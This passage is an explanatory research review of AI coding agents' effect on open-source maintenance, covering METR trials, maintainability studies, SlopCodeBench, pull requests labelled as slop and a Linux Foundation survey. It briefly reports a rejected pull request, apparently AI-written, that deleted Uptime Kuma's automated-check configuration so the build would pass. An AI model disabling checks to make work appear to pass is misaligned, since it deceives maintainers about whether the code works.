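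METR also estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks.

An earlier comparison by METR used 18 harder issues from two large projects, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. According to METR's progress report (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review by METR's own staff. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so reviewers had much more code in which to find problems.

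### One attempt, without feedback

METR's maintainer study is unfair to agents in one respect. It gave them one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, but compared their work with final versions of human patches, most of which had been revised through rounds of review. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, including failures to follow a project's standards.

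METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. But it couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on old versions of the code. In an ordinary pull request, a linter would flag some style faults before a person saw them, and an agent could correct them itself.

The objection is a better defence of agents' abilities than of their effect on maintainers' workload. If a patch needs two rounds of comments before it can be merged, a maintainer has to write those comments. The experiment therefore gives a reasonable picture of what reviewers receive when a contributor submits an agent's first attempt without reading it. It is much less informative about contributors who know the project and correct the agent themselves.

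FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, tests coding agents against standards that maintainers set in advance. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a list of criteria such as correct behaviour, clean style and respect for the project's conventions.

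In October 2026, LLM Reference listed scores of 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.4 for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks. The score combines test results with weighted code quality, so it isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. It also can't be compared with METR's 33%, because Cognition chose difficult tasks, while METR's came from a benchmark of mostly small fixes. The scores indicate that 2026 models still miss a good part of what maintainers want on hard tasks.

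### Speed with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial on AI's effect on developers' speed. Fortune reported that 16 experienced developers took part and expected AI to make them faster. They submitted 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The result became widely known, but the trial tested tools from February to June 2025, before most developers worked with agents.

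METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026 (METR 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. As in the first trial, they described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
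|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

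The main problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would shorten six of them by 5% and the other four by 60%. If the developer submits all ten to a trial, the measured average saving will be 27%, but it will be only 5% if the developer holds back the four that AI helps with most. Random assignment can't correct this, because those four tasks never enter the trial.

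Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers matter by giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that the trial probably missed. This raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The true figure could be higher still, since nobody measured the developers who stayed away.

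Self-reported gains are much larger. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR doubts that the effect is this large. The lowest estimates came from its own staff, who know how far developers' impressions differed from the measurements in the first trial.

Both trials measured only the developer's own time. If AI saved a developer an hour of writing but added an hour to a colleague's review, the results would include only the hour saved. Some participants in the second trial also said that the quality of their finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI. A change in speed may therefore come with better or worse work.

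### People who extend AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability by having people extend somebody else's code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. About 95% of all participants were professional developers.

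| Second phase | AI-assisted code (40 people) | Code without AI (35 people) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

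None of these differences is statistically significant. CodeHealth is a score that falls with each code smell a program finds. It is a product of CodeScene, where Markus Borg works. Test coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests run.

The interval for time is wide. AI-assisted code could have taken anywhere from half as long to about a fifth longer to extend. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people, that chance was about 57%, and the chance of detecting a small effect was 17%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large maintenance penalty, but it could have missed a small or moderate one.

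Borg and colleagues randomized who received which code, but not who used AI to write it. They let people who already liked AI assistants use them, and the group without AI included more advanced Java developers. That difference in skill would tend to make the AI-assisted code look worse, so it can't easily explain why they found no maintainability penalty. Their statistical models also adjusted for Java skill.

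The results exclude the two-thirds of people assigned to the second phase who didn't submit a working solution. If some code was so confusing that people gave up on it, the table doesn't include that difficulty. There is no obvious sign of this, since slightly more people finished with AI-assisted code than with the rest. The times are also imprecise, because about half of the participants in the two phases took breaks, and many of them later estimated their working time.

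The two kinds of code seemed to lead to different faults. Among people extending AI-assisted code, 55% made an overly complex function worse, compared with 31% of those extending code written without AI. But they were also more likely to remove the excess complexity entirely (20% compared with 9%). People extending code written without AI more often passed long lists of plain numbers and text between functions, which makes the values easy to mix up.

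Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024 and early 2025, when the first-phase participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. The researchers saw no one give the whole task to an autonomous agent. Four people each added more than 2,000 lines with AI, but the median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, compared with 166 in the other group. The result applies to code that a developer wrote with an assistant and probably read, which is very different from an agent's pull request that nobody has checked.

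### Agents that extend agents' code

The larger studies of agents include no comparable experiment with people. Researchers have used other agents as maintainers, because an agent can attempt thousands of tasks at little cost. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real projects, deleted the bodies of the functions that an upcoming issue would affect, and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the upcoming issue. The agent then tried to solve that issue twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals.

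The experiment used four models and tasks from four benchmarks. The agent solved fewer issues on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, the same number in one and more in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer changes that affect several files. Some of the other figures are based on very few tasks. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark is a difference of two issues out of 16.

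Judging by the published percentages with the benchmarks combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each solved 25 fewer of the 406 issues all four models attempted on agent-written code than on human-written code. GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number on both. The average drop in solve rate is about 5.5 percentage points. Patel and colleagues ran each attempt only once, and agents often succeed on one try and fail on the next. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to a solution, the human code in 64% of them and the agent code in 36%, so a good deal of the variation has nothing to do with who wrote the code.

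The clearest predictor of failure was a small difference in how the agent's code checked its input or handled errors, while standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the failures. For example, the shipping function returns a price of 49 when an order has no weight. If the original function had stopped with an error, a later developer might write code that relies on that error to ask the customer for the missing weight. That code would look correct but fail with the agent's version, even though the existing tests would still pass.

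In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a drop of nearly the same size. They built 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, with five coding systems and two models, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2).

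In one sequence, Claude Code split some input into lines incorrectly and failed the hidden tests for that change. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed again.

These inherited faults seem to account for the whole difference. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier changes. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', but this was not statistically significant (interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better). Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour rather than code that is harder to work with.

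Patel and colleagues found a drop even though they used only agent code that had passed the existing tests, but the differences in error handling that they identified are also broken behaviour, which those tests didn't cover. The size of the tasks may also matter. In Pan and colleagues' study, the median project has 1,744 lines of Python and the median change is 17 lines. Patel and colleagues found their larger drops in refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, and in the longer tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Pan and colleagues' favourable result also covers only the third of starting points where the agent's earlier work had gone well.

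This makes tests more valuable to maintainers. The agents in both studies couldn't see the tests used to grade them, but in a project that adds a good test with each change, automated checks would catch many inherited faults before the next change builds on them.

It is less certain that code which is hard for an agent is also hard for a person. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) concludes from a controlled comparison that principles that make code easier for people to maintain appear to help agents too. That supports using agents as stand-ins for human maintainers, but an agent can reread a whole file in seconds, so it may cope with long, repetitive code that would exhaust a volunteer.

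### Programs that agents extend again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested models over a longer series of changes. It had 15 models write 36 programs from scratch and extend each one several times, for a total of 196 steps. One program, a search tool for source code, handles only Python at first, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later. At each step the agent received the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of its previous reasoning.

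The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps, and no agent passed every test at every step of any program. This standard is strict because tests from earlier steps carry over, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later step. GPT 5.5 succeeded at 28.1% of the steps when only the tests for new requirements were counted, and at 66.8% when only the behaviour that the requirements stated outright was counted.

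Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code's structure. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Complexity here is roughly the number of separate paths through a function. The shipping function has a complexity of 6, and each new country written in the same style adds two conditions and four lines. With three more countries, its complexity reaches 12 and its length 24 lines, so its mass is 12 × √24, or about 59. If the shop's other functions are all simple and have a combined mass of 41, erosion is 59 / 100, or 59%. Moving the prices into a table would reduce erosion to zero.

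Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote out nearly identical code for each of seven options.

Some increase is normal, since programs become more complicated as they do more. Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. They also report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' programs, but this comparison is weak because a new feature makes up a large part of a small new program, while the same amount of code barely changes the average in a mature project. No human programmers wrote the same 36 programs under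 the same conditions, so the study can't show how much of the difference is due to the agents.

The agents' basic instructions told them only to solve the problem and keep track of the outside libraries they used. Orlanski and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that listed wordy and over-engineered coding patterns to avoid.

| | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
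| GPT 5.3 Codex, basic prompt | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| with list of habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4, basic prompt | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| with list of habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, basic prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| with list of habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| 473 GitHub projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | not applicable |

With this prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average GitHub project, and GPT 5.5 was nearly as concise. This supports METR's view that instructions can fix many quality problems. But GPT 5.5 passed all the tests at 11 fewer of the 196 steps, and each step cost about 11% more. The prompt also did little to slow the decline from one step to the next. Only GPT 5.4's code was better at the end of a program than at the start.

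## Pull requests that maintainers have labelled as slop

Raskin and colleagues collected pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop on their own initiative, whereas the maintainers in METR's experiment graded patches at researchers' request. In 10,000 popular, actively maintained projects, they found 1,786 such pull requests, all in 76 projects and most opened in 2026. Maintainers rejected nearly all of them, usually within hours, for reasons ranging from failed builds to a hunch that AI had written the code.

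### Searching for the word

Maintainers often rename a pull request they regard as slop, so the researchers searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam". They also searched for labels, which maintainers use to sort pull requests, containing "slop", "ai-pr", "ai-spam", "ai spam" or "rejected ai". They found 1,959 matches, of which 1,423 were by label alone, 467 by title alone and 69 by both. Raskin checked them all and removed 173 false positives, for example because "slop" meant something else in that project. About 91% of the matches belonged in the sample, but this doesn't show how many slop pull requests the search missed.

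Raskin then classified every pull request by hand, and Devroey and Vanderose each classified half. Seven had disappeared from GitHub by then, which left 1,779. The three agreed almost perfectly on factual questions, such as who had closed a pull request. They settled the reasons for refusal by discussion and published no measure of agreement on them, so small differences between the counts for different reasons mean little.

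| Month opened | Pull requests marked as slop |
|---|---|
| July 2024 to August 2025 | 0 to 5 a month |
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| November and December 2025 | 36 in all |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| February to April 2026 | roughly 550 to 620 in all (calculated from the total) |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| June 2026 | 327 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

Half of the 76 projects had four or fewer labelled pull requests. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample. Hugging Face's library of AI models, transformers, had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. The habits of a few maintainers can therefore greatly affect the overall figures.

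The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. One account opened 52 of them, but most opened only one. In click, 256 people sent the 291 pull requests, so blocking the most frequent senders would have stopped very few of them.

### Small changes from people who rarely mention AI

The median slop pull request changes 37 lines across two files in one commit. A few very large submissions raise the mean to 1,783 lines. About 94% of slop pull requests add more lines than they delete. Raskin and colleagues compare them with 166,884 pull requests that Gousios and colleagues analysed in 2014, before AI coding tools existed. Those also had a median of one commit and two files, so a maintainer can't recognize a typical slop pull request by its size.

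Two-thirds of the slop pull requests link to an issue, so most senders were trying to address something on the project's list. But when many people give their agents the same issue, maintainers can receive many near-duplicate pull requests. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes an issue in transformers that asked for the same mechanical change in many files. Thirty-nine people each sent a nearly identical pull request for a different file. One combined pull request could have replaced them all, but a maintainer reviewing them individually would have had to repeat the same thinking 39 times.

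Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start in 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of the other contributors were probably hiding it, but others may not have known that the maintainers wanted to be told. Contributors who declare AI use and explain how they checked the result may also be less likely to have their pull requests labelled as slop. Raskin and colleagues didn't count disclosures among unlabelled pull requests, so it is unclear whether 13.9% is unusually low.

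No one confirmed that AI had written the other 84.5%. Raskin and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of pull request authors protested, by denying that they had used AI, asking the maintainers to reopen the pull request or lashing out at them. But the lack of protest is weak evidence of AI use, because a beginner who wrote a clumsy fix by hand and saw it closed as slop might well leave without arguing.

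### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues sorted the maintainers' explanations into 23 kinds of reason, and one pull request can have several. The table below puts these into three groups, covering faults that others could check, the value of the change, and the sender and the use of AI.

| Objection | Reasons, with the number of times maintainers gave them | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that others could check | Breaks the contribution guidelines (88), duplicates an open pull request (76), lacks evidence of testing (67), doesn't fix the problem (64), fails to build (42), addresses an issue already fixed (18), takes over an issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion (15), superseded by another pull request (12) | 382 |
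| The worth of the change | Makes no sense to the maintainer (122), pointless (92), inconsistent (49), speculative (46), too large or too small (37), poor quality (36), trivial (5), possibly malicious (3) | 390 |
| The sender or the use of AI | Breaks the AI policy (141), "looks AI to me" (117), the sender's profile (82), no reply from the sender (20), sent for personal ends such as advertising (13), opposition to AI in principle (9), an AI signature (7) | 389 |
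| None stated | | 439 |

The checkable faults would count against any pull request, whoever wrote it. One submission to Electron, a framework for desktop applications, didn't compile. Another, to the trading program freqtrade, was based on wrong assumptions about the bug it was supposed to fix. Several projects also reject changes without proof of testing, such as a screenshot.

Judging the worth of a change takes more knowledge of the project. One pull request to transformers "fixed" behaviour that its developers had intended, and another changed code that vLLM, a program for running language models, was already phasing out. An outsider reading either diff might see nothing wrong. These faults aren't sharply separate from the checkable ones, however. One change that made no sense to a maintainer removed the configuration of the automated checks from the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma so that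 the build would pass, and anyone could see that this was a bad idea.

AI policy violations are the hardest to classify. If a policy requires contributors to disclose AI use and the sender admits it only when asked, the breach is clear. But the linting tool typescript-eslint allows AI-written code and requires a person to write the description, and a reviewer usually has to guess whether one did. Counting policy violations as checkable faults would raise that group from 33% to 45% of the stated reasons and leave 21% about the sender or the use of AI. So between a fifth and a third of the stated reasons didn't concern the change itself.

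Such reasons can still be sensible. A new account that opens several pull requests in a short time has probably not studied each project, and a maintainer with forty submissions waiting can't study them all. The profile is evidence about the care that went into the code, but a newcomer with a correct fix may have the same profile. "Looks AI to me" is a weaker reason because it gives the sender nothing to correct, though some maintainers may use it as shorthand for faults they don't have time to list. Raskin and colleagues also warn that a maintainer who acts on a hunch may afterwards give a more respectable reason.

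Bots gave another 160 reasons, about half of which were that the pull request broke contribution guidelines, for example by ignoring the description template. Bots closed only 5.9% of the pull requests in the sample, so people were still doing most of this work.

### Refusals without a reason

According to the study's abstract, most of the pull requests received no reason, but the study's count is 439, a quarter of the sample. The true number is probably higher. In transformers and click, 339 pull requests are listed as unexplained. The other 400 or so should have at least one reason each, but the reasons listed for those two projects, including those given by bots, total only 296. At least 100 more pull requests there seem to have no recorded reason, which would raise the unexplained share of the sample to about 30%.

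The transformers and click projects account for 77% of the 439. In other projects, maintainers left only about one slop pull request in ten unexplained. A screenshot published by Hugging Face shows dozens of pull requests to transformers with the label "Code agent slop", most of which maintainers closed within minutes of each other. Raskin and colleagues suspect that maintainers give no explanation because of fatigue, though they say a project may have decided not to argue with such senders, or may discuss such cases in private.

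Other pull requests are often refused without explanation too. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 refused pull requests from the AIDev dataset, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. They found no feedback on 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the people's. Some submitters had closed their own pull requests, which needs no explanation. Even so, there is no sign here that maintainers explain themselves less when they call something slop. If anything, they explain themselves more, and the sender learns something from the label itself.

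### Why projects merged almost none

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, and 27 were still open when the researchers collected the data. In the older sample by Gousios and colleagues, projects merged 84.73%. Much of this difference follows from how Raskin and colleagues found the slop, though they present it as a dramatic difference between slop and other pull requests.

Suppose the web shop receives 100 agent pull requests, merges 40 and refuses 60, and a maintainer labels 20 of the refused ones as slop. The merge rate for pull requests labelled as slop is then 0%, although the project merged 40% of all agent pull requests. Maintainers have little reason to put "slop" in the title of a change they intend to keep, so they mostly apply the label after deciding to refuse the change.

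In Electron, the "ai-pr" label can cause a pull request's closure or follow it. The developer mlaurencin (2026) set up an automatic comment for the label in January 2026, in a pull request titled *ci: add workflow for commenting with new 'ai-pr' label*. By April, adding the label also triggered an attempt to close the pull request. mlaurencin then made it possible to label pull requests that were already closed, so that the label would give "a more accurate metric of the number of AI PRs". The label also indicates who wrote the code rather than how good it is, so the sample may include some decent work that the project refused for other reasons.

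The 0.6% figure therefore shows that maintainers rarely change their minds after calling something slop, but not what share of AI-written pull requests is worth merging. Measuring that share would require someone to label submissions before the merge decision and hide the labels from whoever makes it.

Half of the refused pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, and the mean was 3.25 days. Ordinary pull requests in the older sample were also typically settled within a day, so fast closure doesn't distinguish slop. Most of those six and a half hours were presumably spent waiting for a maintainer to look.

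### Two readings of 76 projects in 10,000

These figures could mean that slop is rare. Fewer than 1% of the projects had any, and even in the peak month there was only one slop pull request for every 29 projects. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the problem may be less severe across open source than it feels to the maintainers affected.

There is good evidence for the opposite reading, that the count is a minimum because most projects don't use such labels. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, most of them from popular GitHub projects, and found 188 stated measures against slop. Of these, 91 were closing the pull request and only four were labelling it. The database rqlite warns that it may close apparent slop "without comment", in which case a search would find nothing. Vitest, a testing tool, does use a label, but the label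 is "maybe automated", which none of the search terms would match.

The count can also miss projects that take stronger measures. PocketBase, a small server program, temporarily stopped outsiders from opening pull requests because of what its policy calls "LLM spam", so it has none to label. Deleted pull requests are missing too. The search covered only pull requests, so it would not have counted the invented security reports that were a problem for curl.

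The results from Afroz and colleagues give a rough idea of how much slop the labels miss. In the 294 popular projects they studied, unmerged pull requests from one-time contributors in 2025 exceeded the forecast by about 50 a week, or more than 200 a month. That year, maintainers across a sample of 10,000 projects never labelled more than 50 pull requests a month as slop. If even a quarter of the extra unmerged pull requests were slop, the 294 projects alone would have had more of it than was labelled in all 10,000. The comparison is loose, since the 294 projects are especially popular and the extra pull requests may not all have involved AI.

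The labels are incomplete even in the transformers library. Hugging Face analysed 772 pull requests to it from June 2025 to April 2026 that the company attributes to agents, while Raskin and colleagues found only 454 marked as slop up to the end of July 2026. Hugging Face regards most of the agents' pull requests as noise but describes a few as useful fixes, so not all of the unlabelled ones deserved the label.

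The count is a firm minimum for how often maintainers used these words, but a less certain one for how much bad AI-written code they received, since it includes pull requests that maintainers refused only for looking AI-written and perhaps some that people wrote by hand. It probably omits far more cases than it wrongly includes, so it is still better read as a minimum, but how far the true figure exceeds it is unknown. Maintainers' own estimates of the slop share rely on memory rather than labels.

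### More slop, or more use of the word

The rise from at most five a month to more than 300 may have happened because maintainers received more slop or because they became more likely to call it that. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of "AI slop" as a meme could explain part of the increase.

In mid-2025 labelling pull requests as slop was still ad hoc. Nakashima and colleagues read 545 refused agent pull requests from before August 2025 and found one that a project owner had closed explicitly out of distrust of AI-written code. The owner attached a custom label and wrote, "I'll name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge". By early 2026 projects such as Electron were making the practice part of their routines. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 were new in 2026. In May 2026, 14 projects labelled a pull request as slop for the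 first time, compared with two to six a month over most of the preceding year. The number of labelled pull requests also peaked that month.

According to Hugging Face, agent pull requests to the transformers library rose nearly fourfold, from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, pull requests labelled as slop across the full sample rose more than twentyfold, from at most eight a month to at least 180. One library can't represent 10,000 projects, and slop may have grown faster than agent pull requests overall. But if transformers is at all typical, a large part of the rise came from maintainers starting to label the kind of pull request they were already receiving.

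The number of pull requests labelled as slop may also have stopped rising with the number that agents submit. It stayed almost level from May to July 2026, although GitHub reports that growth in agents' pull requests picked up around June. Better models may have produced fewer pull requests that deserved the label, or new limits on outside contributions may have kept some of them out. Maintainers may also have tired of labelling pull requests they were about to close anyway.

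## Surveys and discussions among maintainers and contributors

Surveys can also measure slop that maintainers never label. In a 2026 survey by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many large open-source projects, maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are slop. Most contributors in the same survey said they check AI-written code carefully, which conflicts with the maintainers' estimate less than it seems to.

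### The Linux Foundation's survey

The Linux Foundation published its survey results on 20 October 2026. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, sponsored the work. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) says that the foundation recruited the 234 contributors and maintainers through its newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat. The welcome page of the *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* offered a discount on the foundation's courses to anyone who finished the 15-to-20-minute questionnaire.

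The sample was not random. People with strong views on AI, whether for or against it, were probably more willing to take part. Maintainers who had already left open source were unlikely to see the invitation.

The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers had received more contributions since the rise of generative AI. In large projects (more than 50 contributors), the figure was 69%. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in large projects. These estimates come from only 111 people.

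If the 25% is a simple average of the maintainers' answers, it doesn't measure the share of all pull requests that are slop. Suppose nine small projects each receive 10 pull requests a month, 20% of them slop, and one large project receives 900, half of them slop. The ten maintainers' estimates would average 23%, but 468 of the 990 pull requests, or 47%, would be slop. Since large projects reported more slop, the overall share could be higher than 25%.

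Afroz and colleagues' count of pull requests in 294 popular projects suggests a smaller share of slop than maintainers estimated. A quarter of those pull requests would be about 2,000 a week in 2025, but the total exceeded the forecast by only about 520 a week. Slop may have replaced some ordinary pull requests, and there was probably more of it by the time of the survey. But maintainers may also have overestimated, because infuriating submissions are easier to remember than routine ones.

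Burnout was narrowly the top concern in large projects, where 63% of maintainers named it and 60% named the quality of contributions. Even if 100 of the respondents maintained large projects, the difference would be three people. In smaller projects, quality was still the main concern.

### Low quality, AI-generated, or both

Sources describe the 25% in different ways that could change its meaning. The foundation's press release calls these pull requests "low-quality, also known as 'AI slop'". In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Hilary Carter, who leads the foundation's research, describes them as both low-quality and AI-generated. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes them as "low quality or AI-generated".

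Suppose the web shop receives 100 pull requests. AI wrote 40 of them, including 15 bad ones, and people wrote the other 60, including 10 bad ones. The three descriptions then give very different totals:

| Description | Used by | Pull requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | Linux Foundation press release | 25 |
| Low-quality and AI-generated | Carter | 15 |
| Low-quality or AI-generated | Zorz | 50 |

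Zorz's version is probably loose wording, since it would count good AI-assisted work as slop. The difference between the foundation's two versions matters more, because it leaves unclear whether the 25% includes bad code that people wrote by hand. Maintainers may not have been able to tell such code from AI-generated code anyway. About a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions, so their maintainers would often have had to guess.

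Of the maintainers, 53% said AI had not improved trust in their community and 13% said it had. Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »* presents this under a heading about a loss of trust, which is more negative than the result itself, because maintainers who saw no change could also say that AI hadn't improved trust.

### Faster writing and longer reviews

Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spend writing code by 52% on average and the time they spend discussing proposals by 19%. On the most complex tasks, 21% said AI made the work take longer. These are impressions, and METR's trials measured much smaller savings than developers report. Writing code is also only part of the job, so a 52% cut would save about five hours, or 13% of the week, for a developer who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on it.

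People who use AI also said it cut their review time by more than 40%. Three in four maintainers use it to vet contributions, usually to summarize a change or look for logic errors. Yet 64% of maintainers in large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer.

Both answers can be right. If each review takes 40% less time, a maintainer who receives two-thirds more pull requests spends as much time reviewing as before. Faster reading also doesn't shorten the days spent waiting for a free reviewer or for the contributor's answer. Carter adds that more submissions now look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's architecture, so a reviewer may need longer to find the problem.

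Contributors spend some of the time they save with AI on new features, which creates more work for reviewers. According to Goodtech, 63% of developers used the time this way, though 66% also used it to reduce technical debt.

### Careful contributors and full queues

Zorz reports that six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Very few admitted to submitting it unchecked. Some probably described their habits at their best, but maintainers could receive a lot of slop even if every answer were true. Four in ten contributors didn't claim to check this thoroughly, so a quarter of pull requests could easily be bad.

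A few careless people can also send a large share of the pull requests. If 95 contributors send two good ones each and five others send 13 bad ones each, about 25% of the pull requests are slop even though 95% of the contributors are careful. Maintainers quoted in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describe something similar. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, says enthusiastic users were already submitting many near-identical pull requests before AI accelerated the problem.

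But this can't explain every queue. Most senders in Raskin and colleagues' sample had only one pull request labelled as slop. For projects like these, the senders and the survey's respondents are more likely to be different people. Someone who tries an agent on an unfamiliar project for an afternoon probably doesn't read the Linux Foundation's newsletter. Disclosure habits also suggest this. Only about one in five surveyed contributors said they never mention AI, but Raskin and colleagues found a disclosure in just 15.5% of slop pull requests.

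Careful reading also has limits when the reader doesn't know the project. A newcomer could check every line of the shipping function but miss the separate price table. They would truthfully report a thorough check, and the maintainer would still see a flawed change. In the survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But maintainers, who have to provide the mentoring, were more likely to say newcomers now need more of it than to say they need less.

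### What developers say when they discuss "AI slop"

For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes and colleagues studied public discussions that researchers had not prompted. In September 2025, they searched the discussion site Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "ai slop". They kept 12 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News results, 1,154 posts in all.

The researchers drew up 15 themes, and Claude Code assigned them to the posts. Cheong checked every assignment and changed 234. After these changes, 978 posts had at least one theme.

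The most common theme, in 256 posts, was the forces that encourage slop, such as cost-cutting and rewards for quantity. The limitations of AI tools came up in 227 posts and countermeasures in 226. Sarcasm was fourth, with 155 posts, so the burden on reviewers came up in at most 155, or about 16% of the posts with a theme. That doesn't mean the burden matters less to developers, because one long thread can change such counts considerably, and Baltes and colleagues don't claim that the frequencies apply to developers in general.

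The posts describe reviewers' complaints in more detail than the survey does. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another complained that colleagues submit AI output, wait for a reviewer to find the faults, then paste the reviewer's comments into the next prompt. The reviewer is then in effect operating the agent, but more slowly. Developers also proposed remedies, such as refusing pull requests of 500 lines or more, or having the author explain the code in person.

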